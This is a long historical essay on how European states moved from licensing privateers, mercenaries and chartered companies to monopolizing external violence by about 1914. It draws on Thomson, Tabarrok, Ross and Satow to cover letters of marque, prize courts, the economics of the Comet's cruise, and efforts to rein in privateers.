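# How states came to monopolize external violence and abolished privateering

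## What it means for a state to monopolize external violence

A state monopolizes external violence when the people in its territory may use force abroad only on its authority. External violence is armed force, or comparable harm, that people in a state's territory inflict beyond its borders. For about six centuries European rulers had no such monopoly and mostly did not seek one. They licensed shipowners to raid enemy trade, rented regiments from each other, and chartered trading companies that kept armies and fought wars. During the nineteenth century governments gave up or suppressed these practices one at a time. The most explicit step was the 1856 Declaration of Paris, in which the powers that had just ended the Crimean War abolished privateering, the licensing of private warships.

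Around 1700 a merchant could lawfully buy a share in a private warship. In 1703 four London merchants owned the *Cinque Ports Galley* together with its captain and John Mascall, the town clerk of New Romney in Kent. The ship carried twenty guns and ninety men, as W. R. Meyer recounts in *Mascall's Privateers*. England was at war with France and Spain, and a royal proclamation of June 1702 let the owners and crews of private warships keep nine-tenths of the value of what they captured, with the rest going to the Crown. This was respectable business, and Mascall served three times as mayor of his town.

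A merchant with the same plan in 1914 would have found almost no government willing to license it. Virtually every state had joined the Declaration of Paris by then, though Spain and Mexico joined late, through *Acts of Acceptance of Accession* dated January 1908 and February 1909. Navies still wanted merchant ships in wartime, but under the 1907 Hague Convention VII relating to the Conversion of Merchant Ships into War-Ships, a converted ship had the rights of a warship only if it was under the "direct authority, immediate control, and responsibility" of the state whose flag it flew. Its commander had to be in the state's service and its crew under military discipline. A shipowner could still provide a ship to the navy but could no longer wage war with it privately.

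### Weber's definition and where it stops

Most discussions of states and force start from *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture by the German sociologist Max Weber (1919). Weber calls a group of people a state if, inside its own borders, it makes others accept its claim to a monopoly of legitimate physical force. Other institutions and individuals have a right to use force only as far as the state permits it. So a state can keep its monopoly without doing all the fighting itself. A householder who lawfully fights off a burglar does not weaken the monopoly, because the right to do so comes from the state's law.

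Weber's definition does not distinguish 1703 from 1914, because England in 1703 could meet it fully while groups of merchants ran warships for profit. The definition applies to force inside a territory, and the *Cinque Ports Galley* fought on the far side of the world. Even if the definition covered the sea, the ship would be consistent with it, since its owners had the Crown's permission.

The political scientist Janice Thomson addressed this gap in *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994). To her knowledge, nobody had yet studied privateers, mercenaries and armed companies together as cases of non-state violence across borders. She observed that scholars in Weber's tradition generally defined the state by its control over violence without separating violence at home from violence abroad. The sociologist Charles Tilly, for example, traced how rulers took armed force away from regional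 lords, urban militias and private armies within their lands. That history explains how rulers disarmed their lords, but not why they went on giving commissions to shipowners or why later governments stopped.

Of the definitions Thomson compared, only the one by the British sociologist Anthony Giddens covers external as well as internal violence, and he was defining the modern nation-state, not states in general. Thomson took the difference in wording as a sign that states themselves had changed. On her account, states that control both kinds of violence are recent and were in place by about 1900.

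Thomson also asked who has to regard the state's force as legitimate, and her answer was other governments. Popular consent is a poor answer for most of the period because subjects resisted their rulers' claims for centuries. For force used abroad, Thomson's answer seems right on practical grounds alone, because a king's commission protected a captain only if foreign officers and courts honored it.

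### Who decides, who owns, and how force is allocated

"Control" over force can mean several things, and Thomson broke it into three questions:

- Who decides that force will be used, and for what end?
- Who owns the means, which include the labor of soldiers as well as weapons and money?
- Does force reach its user by command or through a market?

Thomson used ownership of a force to mean the right to dispose of it, for instance by lending or selling it. A modern government owns its army in that sense.

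Both governments and private people can supply military force either through the market or outside it. A government that sends troops to an ally out of political sympathy allocates them by command, while a poor government that leases troops to a rich one sells their services. Similarly, the foreign volunteers of the International Brigades fought for the Spanish Republic in the 1930s out of conviction, whereas soldiers of fortune fight for pay. One state can also own soldiers while another decides what they do. For example, when Thomson was writing, Pakistan supplied troops to Saudi Arabia in return for economic aid, and many of them served in Saudi units and wore Saudi uniforms.

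A *privateer* was a privately owned armed ship, or its captain, with a state's commission to capture enemy shipping for profit in wartime. The commission was called a *letter of marque*, a name that had earlier meant a peacetime license to recover a private loss from foreigners. In the *English Letter of Marque Against France and Spain* (1703), the governor of Massachusetts Bay licensed Captain Daniel Plowman to arm the brigantine *Charles*. According to the letter, the Queen had declared the war and named the enemies, and Plowman had applied for permission to fight them.

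A *pirate* uses violence at sea for private ends without any state's authority. Pirates and privateers could attack a merchant ship in exactly the same way, so the legal difference lay in the paperwork. William Kidd left Plymouth in 1696 with one English commission against pirates and another against French merchant ships. In 1701 a London court convicted him of piracy because, according to the introduction to *English Letter of Marque Against Pirates*, he could not produce the papers that would have proved several of his captures were lawful *prizes*, the term for ships and cargoes taken at sea in war. The papers later turned up in the Public Record Office. Even with a commission, a privateer might be treated as a pirate by the other side. The *Cinque Ports Galley* was wrecked on the rocks of a deserted Pacific island, and the Spaniards who found the captain and six surviving men took them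 to Lima and, by Meyer's account, jailed them as pirates.

A *mercenary* is a soldier who serves a foreign army mainly for pay. Definitions differ, partly because the word covers both soldiers who sell their own service and soldiers who may have had little say when a prince leased out their whole regiment. A *filibuster* is a private military expedition against a country with which the home state is at peace, or a person who takes part in one. The best-known filibuster, the American William Walker, ruled Nicaragua for eighteen months in the 1850s. Thomson noted that the United States did nothing to remove him beyond refusing to recognize his government.

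| Form of force | Who decides? | Who owns the means? | Command or market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing army | The state | The state | Command |
| Leased regiment | The states that make the lease | The state that leases it out | Market |
| Privateer | The state names the enemy; owners and captain do the rest | Private owners | Market: investors and crew hope for prizes |
| Filibuster | Private leaders | Private backers, sometimes with a state's soldiers and equipment | Mixed: gain and political aims |
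| Pirate | Captain and crew | Captain and crew | Market: plunder |

Thomson never applied all three questions to a single case. Half of her grid combines the question of who decides with ownership, and the other half combines it with allocation, so several cells here extend her scheme. Her entry for the filibuster is also narrower than the one above. She wanted an example of private people deciding how to use a state's own forces, found few, and suggested certain American expeditions that used army officers, soldiers and equipment. Other filibuster expeditions depended on private financiers.

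Privateering commissions divided authority over force between the state and private people. The government chose the war and the enemy and set rules for the cruise. The owners decided whether to send a ship out at all, and the captain decided where to look and which ships to chase. A naval captain also picks targets, but as an officer whom the state can order elsewhere. Thomson classed privateering as force that the state decides on and private people own. Taken literally, that would mean abolishing privateering changed who owned the warships but left authority with the state, as before. It makes more sense to treat authority over force as a matter of degree, and to say that governments issuing letters of marque kept the broader decisions and delegated the narrower ones to owners and captains.

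A *company-state*, a chartered trading company with powers of government, had still more of that authority. The charter of the Dutch East India Company, which Thomson quotes, allowed it "to make war, conclude treaties, acquire territories and build fortresses". Phillips and Sharman, in *Outsourcing Empire*, call such companies hybrids because their investors ran them for profit but they also held sovereign powers of war, peace and rule. Rulers created them before Europeans had divided public from private spheres, as Blumlo notes in a *Review of Outsourcing Empire*, so asking whether they were "really" public or private is not very useful. In terms of Thomson's questions, a company-state owned its means of war and, within its charter, chose its own enemies, whereas a privateer had to wait until the king had an enemy.

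### The three parts of the settlement

By about 1914, governments had reached a settlement with three parts: states do not license private war, they are responsible for force launched from their territory, and they act against people who use such force without authority.

When governments banned licensing, they limited their own conduct and gave up an advantage. Thomson found that from about 1600, rulers had relied on what she calls plausible deniability. A ruler who authorized a private venture claimed a share of the profits if it succeeded, but called it a private affair if it caused trouble with another state. A government that issues no licenses cannot openly profit from such ventures.

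Thomson pointed out that states could have agreed to be responsible for their own subjects, wherever they went and whomever they fought for, and not for attacks that foreigners launched from their territory. She found attempts at this in how the North African corsairs dealt with European ships whose crews were of mixed nationality, and in how the Mughal emperor dealt with the East India Company. Governments instead made each state responsible for what was launched from its territory, and the Hague conference of 1907 wrote a naval version of this rule into Convention (XIII) concerning the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers. A *neutral*, meaning a state that is not party to a war, must use "the means at its disposal" to stop anyone in its jurisdiction, whatever their nationality, from fitting out or arming a vessel that it has reason to believe will attack a country with which it is at peace.

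The article requires only diligence, so a neutral state has not broken it if it had no reason for suspicion, or if it used the means it had and failed. This helps resolve an apparent contradiction in Thomson's account, where states accept responsibility for violence from their territory but refuse it for violence they did not authorize. A government is directly responsible for the force it orders. For a private raid, it is responsible for what it did to prevent the raid and for what it does about the raiders. It can no longer disown the raid and take no action against the people who launched it.

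The same convention did not prohibit the private arms trade. A neutral government may not itself supply a *belligerent*, a state at war, with warships or ammunition, but it has no duty to stop private exporters from doing so. In 1914 an arms dealer in a neutral port could lawfully ship rifles to either side, while the neutral government had to stop investors in the same port from arming a cruiser and sending it out to attack enemy ships.

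Acting against violators took governments longest, because it needs police, courts and some public willingness. The United States outlawed filibustering in its neutrality law of 1794, but expeditions kept leaving for more than sixty years. Presidents issued proclamations and prosecutors brought indictments, but by Thomson's account local officials subverted the policy and ordinary citizens refused to convict the leaders, whom many of them openly celebrated. She dates the end of private filibustering to after 1860, when the Civil War had greatly strengthened the federal government. She thought it impossible to determine in most cases how hard the government had tried before then, since presidents were willing to overlook expeditions that suited them.

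Both Hague conventions bound only the states that joined them, and they applied in a given war only if every belligerent was a party. They are therefore better evidence of what governments in 1907 thought a proper state should do than of a code in force everywhere. Still, it is telling that delegates who disagreed about much, including whether a merchant ship could become a warship on the high seas, wrote state authority and responsibility into the first article on conversion.

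A state can monopolize the authority to use force and still rely on private labor and private property. Thomson's thesis goes further. She argued that by 1900 states had monopolized the decision to use force, taken over the ownership of armies, and replaced the market in troops with command, though she excepted armaments, which private firms still owned. The settlement as defined above requires only that the state make the decision and take responsibility for it. The convention on converted ships supports this, since none of its articles concerns who owns the vessel. A navy could make a lawful warship by chartering a liner from its owners and putting an officer in command and the crew under military discipline, and it could buy the shells from a private factory.

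A hired fighter differs from a privateer in who chooses to use force against a particular target and which government answers for that choice, not in whether they are paid. A contractor who loads a navy's guns and fires on an officer's order does not weaken the state's monopoly. If the government instead gave the same contractor a list of enemy countries and a share of anything seized from them, it would be licensing private war again, even if a minister signed the contract.

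## How privateering worked, 1243 to 1815

Privateering grew out of two medieval practices, the wartime commission and the peacetime letter of marque. Thomson dates the first English privateering commissions to 1243, when Henry III issued them in return for half of whatever the captains took. The word "privateer" dates only from the seventeenth century, so historians apply it to Henry's captains in retrospect. In the *English Grant to the Captor of Ships* of 1205, King John had already promised the crews of galleys sent to him by Thomas of Galway half their gains, as well as payment for their service. Those galleys were already serving the king, whereas a commission let a private owner go to war at his own expense.

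Thomson dates the first English letter of marque to 1295, though Edward I had granted a similar license in June 1293, when he let three merchants of Bayonne, in Gascony, which he also ruled, recover their losses from the subjects of the king of Castile. The 1295 letter went to Bernard Dongressilli, another Bayonne merchant. He was shipping figs and grapes from Africa to England when bad weather forced him to anchor off Portugal, and men from Lisbon plundered his ship of goods worth £700. Edward allowed him to seize Portuguese goods on land or at sea until he had recovered his loss and expenses. The license ran for five years or as long as the king pleased, and Dongressilli had to answer for anything he took beyond what he was owed.

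Dongressilli could recover his loss from Portuguese who had no part in it. Under medieval ideas of liability, a community was responsible for the wrongs of its members. Kings also had no permanent embassies through which to settle such claims. The weakness of this system was that an innocent merchant who lost a cargo to a reprisal then had a grievance too, and could ask his own king for a letter.

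In the early fifteenth century English kings still issued separate documents for war and for private losses. In the *English Letter of Marque* of 1405, Henry IV let two shipmasters fit out the *James* and the *Trinity* of Bristol at their own cost to fight his enemies, "whosoever they may be". They did not need to have suffered a private loss. The *English Letter of Reprisal Against France* of 1411 concerned a private loss that occurred during a truce, when Normans captured a group of Englishmen and their shipload of wine on Good Friday.

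The two forms merged because governments at war liked to present their attacks as reprisals. Thomson, following the legal historian Francis Stark, notes that each side in a new war claimed to be the injured party. Tabarrok explains in *The rise, fall and rise again of privateers* that rulers stopped asking for proof of a private loss and issued wartime letters valid against any enemy ship. When the U.S. Congress declared war on Britain in June 1812, it authorized the President to issue "letters of marque and general reprisal" against the ships and goods of the British government and all its subjects. Despite the word "reprisal," an American shipowner did not need to have suffered a loss to receive one.

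### A cruise, step by step

A privateering cruise can be traced in some detail for the War of 1812, because Congress wrote down the rules and historians know how one successful ship, the schooner *Comet* of Baltimore, divided her prize money. *Privateers! Their History and Future* (Tabarrok and Nowrasteh 2015) uses the *Comet* as its main example. Her owners were wealthy investors who had seen the war coming. Fitting out a typical privateer cost about $25,000, not counting advances on the crew's wages.

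The owners first needed a commission. *An Act concerning Letters of Marque, Prizes, and Prize Goods*, passed by the U.S. Congress, required them to apply in writing and let the President revoke the commission at any time. They also had to post a bond, which they would forfeit if the ship broke the rules. The bond was $5,000 for a ship with fewer than 150 men and $10,000 for one with a larger crew. At least two people with no stake in the voyage had to guarantee it. For a $25,000 ship, the smaller bond increased the owners' possible loss by a fifth. A court could also sell the ship to pay damages to people the crew had wronged.

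The government then told the captain what he could and could not do. James Monroe, the Secretary of State, signed a copy of the act for Captain George Taylor of the *Amiable*, together with instructions for private armed vessels. The owners decided where the ship would hunt. In January 1815 the owners of the *Saranac* told her captain to cruise for ten days east of Bermuda and then for twenty days off Barbados. If he still had enough men to crew captured ships, he was to go on to Madeira, and after that he could use his own judgment.

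The *Comet* received her commission on June 29, eleven days after the declaration of war, and left Baltimore on July 12. She took her first prize two weeks later. In mid-August she met the *Hopewell*, a British ship of 346 tons with fourteen guns and a crew of twenty-five. The *Hopewell* was carrying sugar, molasses, cotton, coffee and cocoa from Surinam, a cargo her captain expected to sell in London for £40,000. She had left port with five other ships for protection but had lost sight of them two days earlier. The *Comet* fired a warning shot, the *Hopewell* fired back, and after several broadsides the British captain surrendered.

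A captor who wanted to sell a prize put some of his own men aboard to sail her to a friendly port. Each prize reduced his crew, so privateers sailed with far more men than they needed to work the ship. A captor who was short of men or far from port could ransom the prize instead. Captain Thomas Boyle of the *Comet* ransomed at least four prizes for $5,000 each. The British captain promised the money on behalf of the ship's owners, and Boyle gave him a paper that protected the ship from other American privateers.

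A shipowner had reason to pay the ransom even after the ship was safely home. Boyle's employers could not sue a British owner in a British court, but they could sue the captain who had guaranteed the ransom, and he could sue the owner. They could also have a court seize the owner's other ships when these entered American or neutral ports. Privateers often kept an officer hostage until the money arrived. Parliament made ransom promises unenforceable in 1782, but British merchants kept paying because foreign courts would still enforce the promises.

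Ransom suited both the captor and the merchant, but it did less for the government that had issued the commission, because the enemy kept the ship and her sailors. Prisoners raised the same problem. They were expensive to feed and guard, so captains often released them on parole, a promise that restricted what they could do afterwards. In August 1813 the U.S. Congress offered privateers $25 for every prisoner they delivered to an American port and set aside $50,000 for the payments.

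### The prize court

A privateer did not own a prize until a court had condemned it, or ruled that the capture was lawful. Before then, the privateer's crew could not sell the ship or disturb the cargo. They had to prove that an enemy owned the property, mainly from the captured ship's register, cargo manifest and clearance certificates. The court also questioned the captured officers, crew and passengers.

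Britain's *Naval Prize Act 1739* set short deadlines. Court officers had three days from the captor's request to carry out a monition, a formal notice calling on anyone with a claim to come forward. Claimants had twenty days to respond, and five days to give security for double the captor's costs in case the claim failed. The security requirement must have discouraged frivolous claims, and probably some good claims by owners who were far away or short of money.

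American courts rejected the first two prizes of the War of 1812 because the British captains had not had a chance to learn that the war had begun. A court could also order a privateer's owners to pay damages for a capture made without good reason. Tabarrok considers the courts surprisingly fair to enemy owners. We can't tell from individual rulings how often captors lost, but these rulings show that the hearing was more than a formality. American prize courts also sat abroad, and Benjamin Franklin acted as judge in one in Paris during the War of Independence.

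Once a court condemned a prize, a federal marshal sold it. *An Act in addition to the act concerning letters of marque*, which the U.S. Congress passed in January 1813, required him to hold a public auction within sixty days.

### Dividing the *Hopewell*

Taxes, duties and auctioneers' fees typically took about half of what a prize was worth. The owners of the privateer usually kept half of the rest, and the other half went to the captain and crew. On the *Comet*, the crew's half was divided into 270 shares. Boyle set aside 13.25 of them as rewards for sailors, such as the first to sight a prize or the first to board one that resisted. An able seaman with two shares received $210.78 from the *Hopewell*.

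| Recipient | Shares | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Captain Boyle | 16 | $1,686.24 |
| First lieutenant | 9 | $948.51 |
| Captain of marines | 6 | $632.34 |
| Able seaman | 2 | $210.78 |
| Inexperienced hand | 1 | $105.39 |
| Reserve for rewards | 13.25 | $1,396.42 |
| All crew shares, including those above | 270 | $28,455.30 |

Tabarrok and Nowrasteh report the payments to Boyle and the seaman, and the other amounts are calculated from the value of a share. If the owners took the usual half, they also received about $28,500, for a total of roughly $57,000 after deductions. If the deductions were typical too, the *Hopewell* and her cargo brought in roughly $114,000.

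This was about what the seaman would have earned in seven months of other work. It was also his only pay on a ship like the *Comet*, built or hired purely to raid, so a cruise without prizes earned him nothing. Merchant ships that carried a commission on trading voyages paid ordinary wages plus shares in any prize. Injured men received insurance payments, and a dead man's shares went to his heirs.

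The *Comet*'s owners made an estimated $220,000 over the war. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh conclude that investors in privateering could obtain consistent returns, but the *Comet* is weak evidence for this because she was one of the successful ships. Thomson reports that 517 American privateers took prizes worth $39 million in that war, or about $75,000 per ship. By a rough calculation, after the usual deductions and the crew's half, the owners of an average ship would have received about $19,000, less than the cost of fitting her out. They could still sell the ship if she survived, and some also earned money carrying cargo, but they lost money whenever the British recaptured a prize on her way to port. The *Yankee* alone captured or destroyed $5 million worth of British property, so the average for the other ships was lower.

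### Why rulers liked the system, and how they adjusted it

Privateering appealed to rulers because it gave them naval force without taxation. A navy needed money in peace as well as in war, and until the late nineteenth century most governments were bad at collecting taxes. Privateers cost the treasury little beyond the prize courts, and when peace came, owners could return their ships to trade. Rulers could also invest in privateering voyages, as Elizabeth I did when she helped finance Francis Drake's raid on Peru. By Thomson's account, the raid repaid its backers forty-seven times over.

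Rulers also had political reasons to use privateers. In *Commerce and Crime*, Gathmann and Hillmann argue that privateering compensated merchants for the trade they lost in wartime, which tied them to the ruler's cause. They model the conflict between two trading states as a prisoner's dilemma. Both states would be richer if all their merchants stuck to trade, but each can gain by raiding an undefended rival, so both end up spending resources on attack and defense. States that gain less from trade give up less by raiding. This fits eighteenth-century France, whose commerce suffered more in wartime than Britain's and which relied more on privateers.

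But rulers could not just order merchants to become privateers. Ross, in *The Provision of Naval Defense in the Early American Republic*, treats the decision as a comparison of expected profits. A shipowner would raid if he expected raiding to earn more than carrying cargo, and he would leave his ship idle if he expected neither to be profitable. Raiding was more attractive when the enemy had many merchant ships and captors had many friendly ports where they could send prizes. Governments had little control over either condition, but they could change the terms they offered privateers.

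Henry VIII changed nearly all of these rules at once by letting any subject fit out a ship against the French and the Scots without a license or a bond. Thomson dates the offer to 1544, during a war with France, though the published text of the *English Letter of Marque Against Scotland and France* is dated 1543. Earlier privateers had to share their prizes with a string of officials, and Thomson thinks this and a crackdown on piracy had weakened the king's forces at sea. Captors could now keep everything they took, without accounting for it in any court or paying the Lord Admiral his share. They were still forbidden to rob the king's own subjects or foreigners under his safe-conduct, but Henry had given up the two main ways of finding out whether they had, the bond and the court hearing.

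In 1708 Parliament gave up the tenth of each prize that the Crown had claimed since 1702, but kept the prize courts. In American waters, according to Parliament's *Trade to America Act 1710*, owners of private warships had the "sole Interest and Property" in their prizes once a court had condemned them, subject to customs duties. By 1710 Parliament had found that these duties largely kept prize goods out of the colonies, and it altered them from the following June. Private ships could support themselves through captures, but guarding other people's cargo earned them no prize money. Parliament's *Cruisers and Convoys Act, 1708* assigned at least 43 navy ships to protect merchant shipping, in addition to the battle fleet and the convoys to distant places.

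According to Thomson, the terms of 1708, which included a bounty for prisoners, produced more privateering than England had ever seen. But generous terms were not always enough. In the war that began in 1739, Parliament again offered captors the whole value of Spanish prizes, yet privateers took only thirty between 1739 and 1741. Parliament was still building on those terms in the *Naval Prize Act 1743*. The government had been discouraging privateers in the war's early years because it feared that attacks on neutral ships would bring France into the war. English privateering boomed once France joined. Rich French cargoes and official encouragement arrived at the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

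### How many ships privateers captured

Gathmann and Hillmann count nearly 7,000 privateering ships from Britain alone between 1702 and 1783. Thomson reports that 792 American privateers captured or destroyed 600 British vessels, worth about $18 million, in the War of Independence, and that 517 took 1,300 prizes in the War of 1812. The average American privateer thus took fewer than one prize in the first war and about two and a half in the second.

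The number of ships in the War of Independence is fairly reliable, since Tabarrok and Nowrasteh use different sources and put it at about 700. But any total depends on which ships count as privateers. Many commissions went to what Ross calls letter-of-marque traders, merchant ships that carried extra guns and took a prize if they happened to meet one. Counting them with the full-time raiders makes privateering look larger and the average ship less successful.

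The American capture figures deserve more caution. Thomson took them from Edgar Stanton Maclay's 1899 history of American privateers, and Maclay was convinced that privateers had decided the War of Independence. Captures were also not always lasting losses to the enemy, because captors ransomed some ships and lost others to recapture.

Thomson's sources also conflict. For the Seven Years' War of 1756 to 1763, she cites an estimate that English ships took 1,000 French prizes in the first four years, and she writes that French privateers took more than 300 English ships. But she also quotes Stark, who thought that English shipping losses in that war were more than double those of the French. These claims can all be true only if the counts leave out a large part of the war.

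French privateers took fewer prizes per ship over time. Thomson reports about four per ship in the war of 1778 to 1782 and only about one in the wars of 1793 to 1815. They still took 2,100 British vessels in the French Revolutionary wars alone, but they needed many more ships to do it. Ross's analysis suggests that enemy naval strength was a reason, because a large navy can escort merchant ships in convoys and retake prizes before they reach port. By then the French faced the strongest navy in the world.

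Insurance rates are another measure of the threat, since merchants paid them whether or not they lost a ship. During the War of Independence, according to one report that Thomson cites from Maclay, British rates reached 30 percent of the insured value for ships in convoy and 50 percent for ships sailing alone. Stark put losses to the West Indian trade at 66 percent. If he meant that two-thirds of the ships never arrived, insurers charging those rates would have gone bankrupt, so he was probably describing a short period or a fall in the trade as a whole. The insurance rates were peaks, but a merchant who paid 30 percent to insure a convoyed cargo had to sell it at a much higher price to make a profit.

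The best quantitative evidence is for British privateers. Hillmann and Gathmann (2010), in *Overseas Trade and the Decline of Privateering*, collected data on 2,483 British cruises and found that they harmed enemy trade. This does not show whether the harm changed the outcome of wars.

### Whether raiding decided wars

Maclay argues that attacks on British commerce, not the victories at Saratoga and Yorktown, struck the "mortal blows" to British power in America. Tabarrok claims more moderately that privateers "helped win" the War of Independence and the War of 1812. His case rests largely on cost and speed. The United States had about 100 navy ships in the first war and seven times as many privateers. In 1812 the navy had eight seaworthy ships, while private owners had a fleet at sea within a month. He and Nowrasteh call privateering a cost-effective way to wage economic war.

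Ross replies that economic war is only part of what a navy does. He lists four tasks: carrying out an invasion, stopping one, protecting one's own trade and attacking the enemy's. Navies did all four, while privateers usually did only the last, because it was the only one that paid. Thomson quotes the historian Frank Sherry, who pointed out that privateers in the War of Independence were nearly useless against the Royal Navy, so Britain could hold the major ports and move its troops as it chose. That changed only when a French fleet cut off the British army at Yorktown. In the War of 1812, American privateers could not prevent the Royal Navy from landing troops around Chesapeake Bay and at New Orleans.

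Congress might have paid privateers to do other jobs, as it paid them for prisoners. Tabarrok himself explains why this would have been difficult, and Ross adopts his explanation. A government can pay by results when it can count them, and captured ships are easy to count. It is much harder to set a price for an invasion that never happened or a convoy that arrived safely. With a navy, the government could pay wages and give orders. Tabarrok and Ross therefore disagree only about how much commerce raiding was worth on its own.

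Privateering cost the treasury little, but it cost the country as a whole more. Privateers needed large crews, so they made sailors more expensive for the navy and took ships and men away from ordinary trade. When war had already stopped that trade, as it had for many French merchant ships, a country gave up little by sending its idle ships out to raid.

British privateers did well in the middle of the eighteenth century, but Stark saw little effect on the peace treaties. France lost the Seven Years' War even though, by his figures, it had destroyed far more shipping than it lost. The American wars support Tabarrok's argument better, because Britain depended on trade and had to divert warships to protect it. During the War of Independence the navy had to escort merchant ships even between Ireland and England. Privateers seem to have made both wars more expensive for Britain. Maclay's stronger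 claim would require evidence that these costs, and not the defeat at Yorktown, persuaded the British government to give up. His totals of ships and cargoes can't show that.

Naval officers liked prize money too. During the War of 1812 the Secretary of the Navy ordered Lieutenant William Henry Allen of the USS *Argus* to destroy the ships he captured. Allen disobeyed and tried to send some home as prizes. This left him short of men, and Ross counts the shortage among the reasons the *Argus* lost its last battle. Privateer owners, by contrast, sent their captains out to take prizes.

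## Why privateers were hard to control and what states tried

A captain who earned money only from prizes had a reason to stop ships he should have left alone. Neutral merchant ships were tempting targets, especially when enemy merchant ships carried guns or sailed in convoy. The neutral country would complain to the government that had issued the commission. Governments could respond with bonds, court hearings and limits on which ships could sail, but Thomson points out that every restriction made privateering less attractive to investors. A government that wanted many privateers had to keep its rules light, which left it little control over what they did.

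Investors sometimes backed privateers despite strict rules. In 1681 France began requiring privateers to post a bond of 15,000 livres and carry at least six guns, and it banned ransoms for prizes above a certain value. French privateering still peaked between 1689 and 1697, when war had cut the ports off from their usual trade. Such rules probably deterred owners mainly when they had better uses for their ships.

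Thomson puts more of the blame on rulers, who habitually kept plausible deniability and so made it hard for a captain to know which orders they meant.

### Spanish protests against Raleigh and Morgan

After England made peace with Spain, Sir Walter Raleigh kept raiding Spanish America because he wrongly assumed that the Crown would secretly tolerate it. (Strictly, he was no longer a privateer, since there was no war.) The Spanish ambassador protested, and in 1618 James I had Raleigh arrested and executed. Thomson calls the ambassador's protest perhaps the first major one against privateering to produce results. English privateering declined for a while afterwards. But James had relied on a 1603 death sentence for treason, so the execution did not change any rule.

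Half a century later Henry Morgan attacked Panama from Jamaica, where the governor handed out letters of marque freely. England had promised Spain in a 1670 treaty that it would restrain such raids. The Spanish called Morgan a pirate, and the English government arrested the governor and summoned Morgan home to answer for the attack. It then sent the governor back to Jamaica as chief justice, knighted Morgan and later made him lieutenant-governor. A captain who compared the two careers could reasonably have concluded that the Crown would not always enforce its promises to Spain.

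### Frederick the Great and the Silesian loan

Frederick II of Prussia had no navy that could protect his merchants from British privateers, but he used a debt to British investors as leverage. The Emperor Charles VI had borrowed £250,000 in London in 1735, secured on the revenues of Silesia. Frederick then conquered Silesia and took over the debt in the peace treaty of 1742. Satow (1915) traces the episode in *The Silesian Loan and Frederick the Great*.

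When France and Britain went to war in 1744, the British minister Lord Carteret assured the Prussian envoy that Britain would not interfere with Prussian ships unless they carried supplies for a besieged place or *contraband*, meaning goods such as weapons that a belligerent may seize even from neutrals. By the envoy's account, Carteret added that timber, hemp and tar for shipbuilding did not count as contraband. Carteret would not put any of these assurances in writing.

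British privateers and warships captured Prussian ships anyway. In 1746 a privateer's crew boarded the *Demoiselle Elisabeth* as she left an anchorage off Kent and took wine, brandy, vinegar, utensils and the sailors' clothing. The Prussians never found out who owned the privateer. In a later case, one privateer stopped the *Petit David* and took her papers. A second then captured her and brought her into Liverpool, where her captain no longer had the documents for his defense. Henry Legge, the British envoy in Berlin, wrote home that privateers "hunting in couples" could make any ship on the ocean a lawful prize. He had already described some of their conduct as "something nighly related to Pyracy".

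The Prussian complaints had weaknesses too. The Duke of Bedford, a British secretary of state, believed that Prussian merchants were lending their names to protect French cargoes. Satow doubts that a Prussian owned the wine and brandy on the *Petit David*, which was sailing between two French ports. Navy ships also made some of the captures, so better control of privateers would not have ended the dispute.

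More fundamentally, Carteret had promised something the courts would not enforce. When a privateer captured a Prussian ship carrying hemp and staves, for example, a court condemned at least part of the cargo as contraband. Bedford explained that a prize judge had to follow the law of nations and any treaties, and could not consider what a minister had said in conversation. Legge replied that a foreign diplomat could not be expected to know the English constitution and had to be able to rely on a minister's word.

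By the end of 1751 Frederick had repaid all but £45,000 of the principal. He set up a commission to assess his subjects' losses, and in 1752 he refused to repay the rest of the loan until Britain compensated them. The British government answered that he had no right to make private bondholders pay for a dispute between states. Frederick was in effect reviving the medieval reprisal, but the king himself now collected the compensation.

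The two governments settled in January 1756 because they wanted an alliance to keep France out of Germany. Frederick released the money, and Britain paid £20,000 to settle all the Prussian claims. Thomson writes that Frederick compensated his merchants with the interest on the loan. Satow, whose account is more detailed, writes that the merchants were paid from the British £20,000 and that each received somewhat less than two-thirds of what the Prussian commission had claimed for him.

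Britain did not change its prize law. The alliance was expected to save Britain up to £500,000 a year that it would otherwise have spent on Russian troops to defend Hanover, George II's German territory, so £20,000 was a low price. A neutral state with no British debt to withhold and no alliance to offer could not expect the same treatment.

### British rules during the Seven Years' War

Britain and France were openly at war again within months, and this time British merchants and insurers joined neutrals in complaining. Thomson reports that insurers' losses were mounting by 1758. Neutral countries had also retaliated against British trade, which raised merchants' insurance costs. Some privateers captured ships that British prize courts had just released.

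In March 1759 the Admiralty announced in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, that people who were, or pretended to be, English privateers had robbed many English and neutral ships in the Channel. It offered £500 for information leading to a conviction, and another £500 for help in convicting anyone who assisted the robbers or received stolen goods. Crew members who informed on the others could receive a pardon, but commanders could not.

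Parliament blamed a rule in an act it had passed early in the war. The rule required the Admiralty to give a commission to any owner who asked for one and posted the usual security, however small the ship. The *Naval Prize Act 1758* repealed it from June 1, 1759. To get a commission in Europe, a ship now had to be at least 100 tons and carry ten guns and forty men, unless the Admiralty made an exception. Small boats were cheap to fit out but too weak to take an armed merchant ship, so their crews probably had more reason to rob whoever passed.

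The act also let the Admiralty cancel commissions, although slowly. A privateer in the Channel lost its commission twenty days after the Admiralty notified the owners, or sooner if the captain received notice. The delay was three months in North America and the West Indies, and six months in the East Indies. Privateers that met the new standard had as much to gain from prizes as before.

According to Thomson, the size limit eliminated the "little fishermen-privateers" and improved the behavior of larger ones. In September 1759 the Admiralty published another notice in The Gazette about privateer crews who had robbed neutral ships. The notice covered the whole war up to then, so it does not show how many of the robberies happened after the new act took effect.

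The size limit did not apply to commissions issued in the colonies, where Britain had a serious dispute with Spain. The Spanish envoy complained of British violence against Spanish subjects in America. In a letter published by MosaicNC, the British government warned the governor of the Leeward Islands that such conduct could lead to "odious disputes with all the neutral Powers of Europe". In *The Uneasy Neutrality*, McLachlan considers British privateers' capture of Spanish ships one of the chief causes of Spain's declaration of war in 1761.

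Much of what angered neutrals was also British policy. Under the Rule of 1756, Britain refused to let neutral ships take over trade with French colonies that had been closed to them in peacetime. *Balancing Strategy* recounts how the judge Lord Hardwicke tried to make this rule the standard for neutral ships carrying enemy goods, and how arguments over one captured Spanish ship, the *Jesús, Maria, y José*, and negotiations between Britain and Spain influenced each other. A captain who seized a ship under the rule was doing what his government wanted, so tighter licensing could not prevent such seizures.

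### Privateers who became pirates

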